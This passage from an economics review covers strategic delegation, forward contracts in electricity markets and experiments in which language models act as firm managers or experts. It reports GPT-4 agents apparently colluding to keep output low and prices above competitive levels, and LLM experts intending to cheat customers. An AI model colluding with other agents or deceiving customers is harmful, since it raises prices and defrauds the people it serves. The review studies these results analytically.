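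Vroom contributes a model but no field data. In the model, a firm can separate production from marketing and let the two negotiate an internal price. If that price is above cost, the marketing manager acts as if costs were higher and sells less. Two identical firms may then choose opposite designs, with one decentralised and rewarded for hurting its rival, and the other centralised and rewarded for its rival's success. Vroom points to General Electric and Westinghouse, which dominated the market for turbine generators. General Electric emphasised decentralisation and beating competitors, while Westinghouse kept tight central control. The example resembles the model's prediction, but one pair of companies is too little evidence to conclude that they organised themselves differently because of each other.

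### Contracts in electricity markets

Electricity looks like a good place to test the theory of forward sales, because a few large generators often dominate the market and sell much of their output under contract. Le Coq lists several studies, including Wolak (2000), which conclude that contracts reduce generators' market power. In 2000, during California's power crisis, a committee of independent advisers accepted this reasoning and recommended that the state remove its restrictions on forward contracting.

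Electricity generators have an obvious reason to sell forward apart from influencing rivals, since spot prices can rise or fall sharply within a day. Once a generator has sold forward, it competes harder whatever its reason for doing so. Data on prices and contracts can therefore show that a forward position changes the holder's behaviour. Showing that a generator sold forward to make its rivals produce less would also require knowing what the rivals saw and whether they cut output in response. Comparing generators that chose their contracts with those whose contracts a regulator imposed would help.

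Le Coq also warns that generators may not always compete as the model assumes. In one of her models, long-term contracts with a ceiling on the spot price help generators collude, much as forward sales do in Liski and Montero's model.

### Language models that choose output

Researchers have recently tested language models in the role of manager. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, Deshpande and Jacobson (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4, already an old model when the paper appeared, to choose a firm's output and how much it invested in lowering costs. They gave the model its own past decisions, total output, prices and its own profits, but not the demand formula or its competitor's identity.

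GPT-4 found the Nash strategy in all three runs against a program that always produced the Nash output, and it also did so against a program that always chose its best response to the previous period. But when two copies of GPT-4 faced each other, they held output down. Over nine runs of 300 periods each, average prices ranged from about 110 to more than 180 per cent of the Nash level, and some prices passed 200 per cent. In a market with five unequal firms, prices were 12 to 32 per cent above the Nash level. The four larger firms limited their output, while the smallest produced more than its Nash output and sometimes more than doubled its profit.

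Deshpande and Jacobson interpret the two-firm result as deliberate collusion because the agents nearly always invested the right amount, and best responses would have brought both firms to the Nash output in about three steps. This evidence makes simple incompetence unlikely, but it does not show that either agent would punish the other for expanding, which is how collusion normally survives. An agent might also find it harder to learn from a rival that keeps changing its output than from a fixed program.

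The experiment provides little direct evidence about strategic distortion, because no owner chose a biased instruction and no agent saw another's instructions before choosing its output. The agents also produced less than the Cournot level, whereas the owners in Fershtman and Judd's model use sales bonuses to raise output above it. The researchers could make the experiment more relevant simply by having one firm commit to producing, say, 40 per cent more than its Nash output and testing whether the language model cuts its own output in response.

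One part of the study does show agents adapting to a rival's fixed rule. When best-response programs replaced the two largest of the five firms, the remaining agents moved closer to their Nash outputs and prices fell almost to the Nash level. The agents did not know the rule had changed, so they must have reacted to its effects on the market. Kolumbus and Nisan's theory of learning agents relies on the same kind of reaction.

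### Experts with visible objectives

Customers often cannot tell whether their car needed a repair, even after a garage has done it. Economists call such services credence goods. A seller that could prove it wants to treat customers well might attract more of them, which would make an unselfish objective profitable.

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) tests this idea with human customers. Human experts decided whether to let a language model set their prices and choose treatments, and in some versions they also chose the model's objective, such as caring about fairness. Customers could see the objective in some markets but not in others. Erlei and Meub (2026) summarise the result in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, writing that experts who cared about customers could outcompete selfish ones by delegating to a model with a visible objective.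 When customers could not see the objective, they trusted language models less than human experts.

This design comes closest to the theory because it varies whether the counterparty sees the instruction. But an expert who already cares about her customers and tells her model to do the same is showing her real preferences, not distorting them. Strategic distortion would require a selfish expert to choose a generous objective because it brings in business. Both experts could choose the same objective, so a test would need to measure how generous they are when no customer is watching.

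Erlei and Meub replaced both the experts and the customers with GPT-5.1. In each market, four experts competed for four customers. The researchers assigned the experts' objectives and ran 600 single-round markets, plus others with 16 rounds. In the single-round markets without rules on treatment or pricing, customers almost always stayed away unless the experts had instructions to maximise the combined payoff of both sides. Experts with this objective attracted nearly every customer but charged so little that they lost money. The researchers told customers only that the other players were AI agents, so customers had to judge the experts by their prices. The experiment therefore shows that an agent's objective changes its behaviour, but it does not show whether announcing the objective changes how customers behave.

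It also shows that customers can overlook a credible commitment. When customers can verify which treatment they received, an expert can remove his incentive to cheat by earning the same margin on cheap and expensive treatments. Selfish experts did set such prices on average, charging 5 for a treatment that cost them 2 and 9 for one that cost 6, but no customers went to them. Customers did go to experts with no stated objective, who charged 4 and 7 and so earned more from the cheap treatment, which fails half the time. The customers responded to the price levels and ignored what the margins implied. They may have been right to distrust the selfish experts, many of whom intended to cheat even when they had nothing to gain from it.

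### Which predictions have faced a direct test

In a direct test, researchers let someone choose a biased position, or vary whether the counterparty can see it, and measure what happens next. In an indirect test, they look for patterns that the theory would explain.

| Prediction | Type of test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Owners choose aggressive incentives under quantity competition | Direct, in the laboratory | Mixed, with more experiments for it than against |
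| Rivals retreat when they see those incentives | Direct, in the laboratory | Weakly with the Tilburg participants, mostly not with the Berlin ones |
| Owners choose soft incentives under price competition | Direct, in the laboratory | Not supported |
| Forward trading makes sellers produce more | Direct, in the laboratory | Supported for beginners, but much less for experienced sellers |
| A responder gains from an agent with a hidden contract | Direct, in the laboratory | Contradicted |
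| Customers respond to an expert's visible objective | Direct, with human customers | Supported |
| Firms use sales-based pay to influence rivals | Indirect, from executive pay | Supported for industries that compete on quantity |
| Generators sell forward to influence rivals | Indirect, from prices and contracts | Hard to separate from protection against risk |
| Firms keep biased algorithms because they earn more | No test in these experiments | Open |

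The largest gap is whether owners would still distort the contracts if rivals could not see them, a question Potters and Yang leave to future work. Running the same market with public and with secret contracts would answer it and show how much of the aggression in their experiment was unrelated to influencing rivals. To study algorithms, researchers would need to let firms choose among estimates with different biases and keep the market running long enough for rivals to react.
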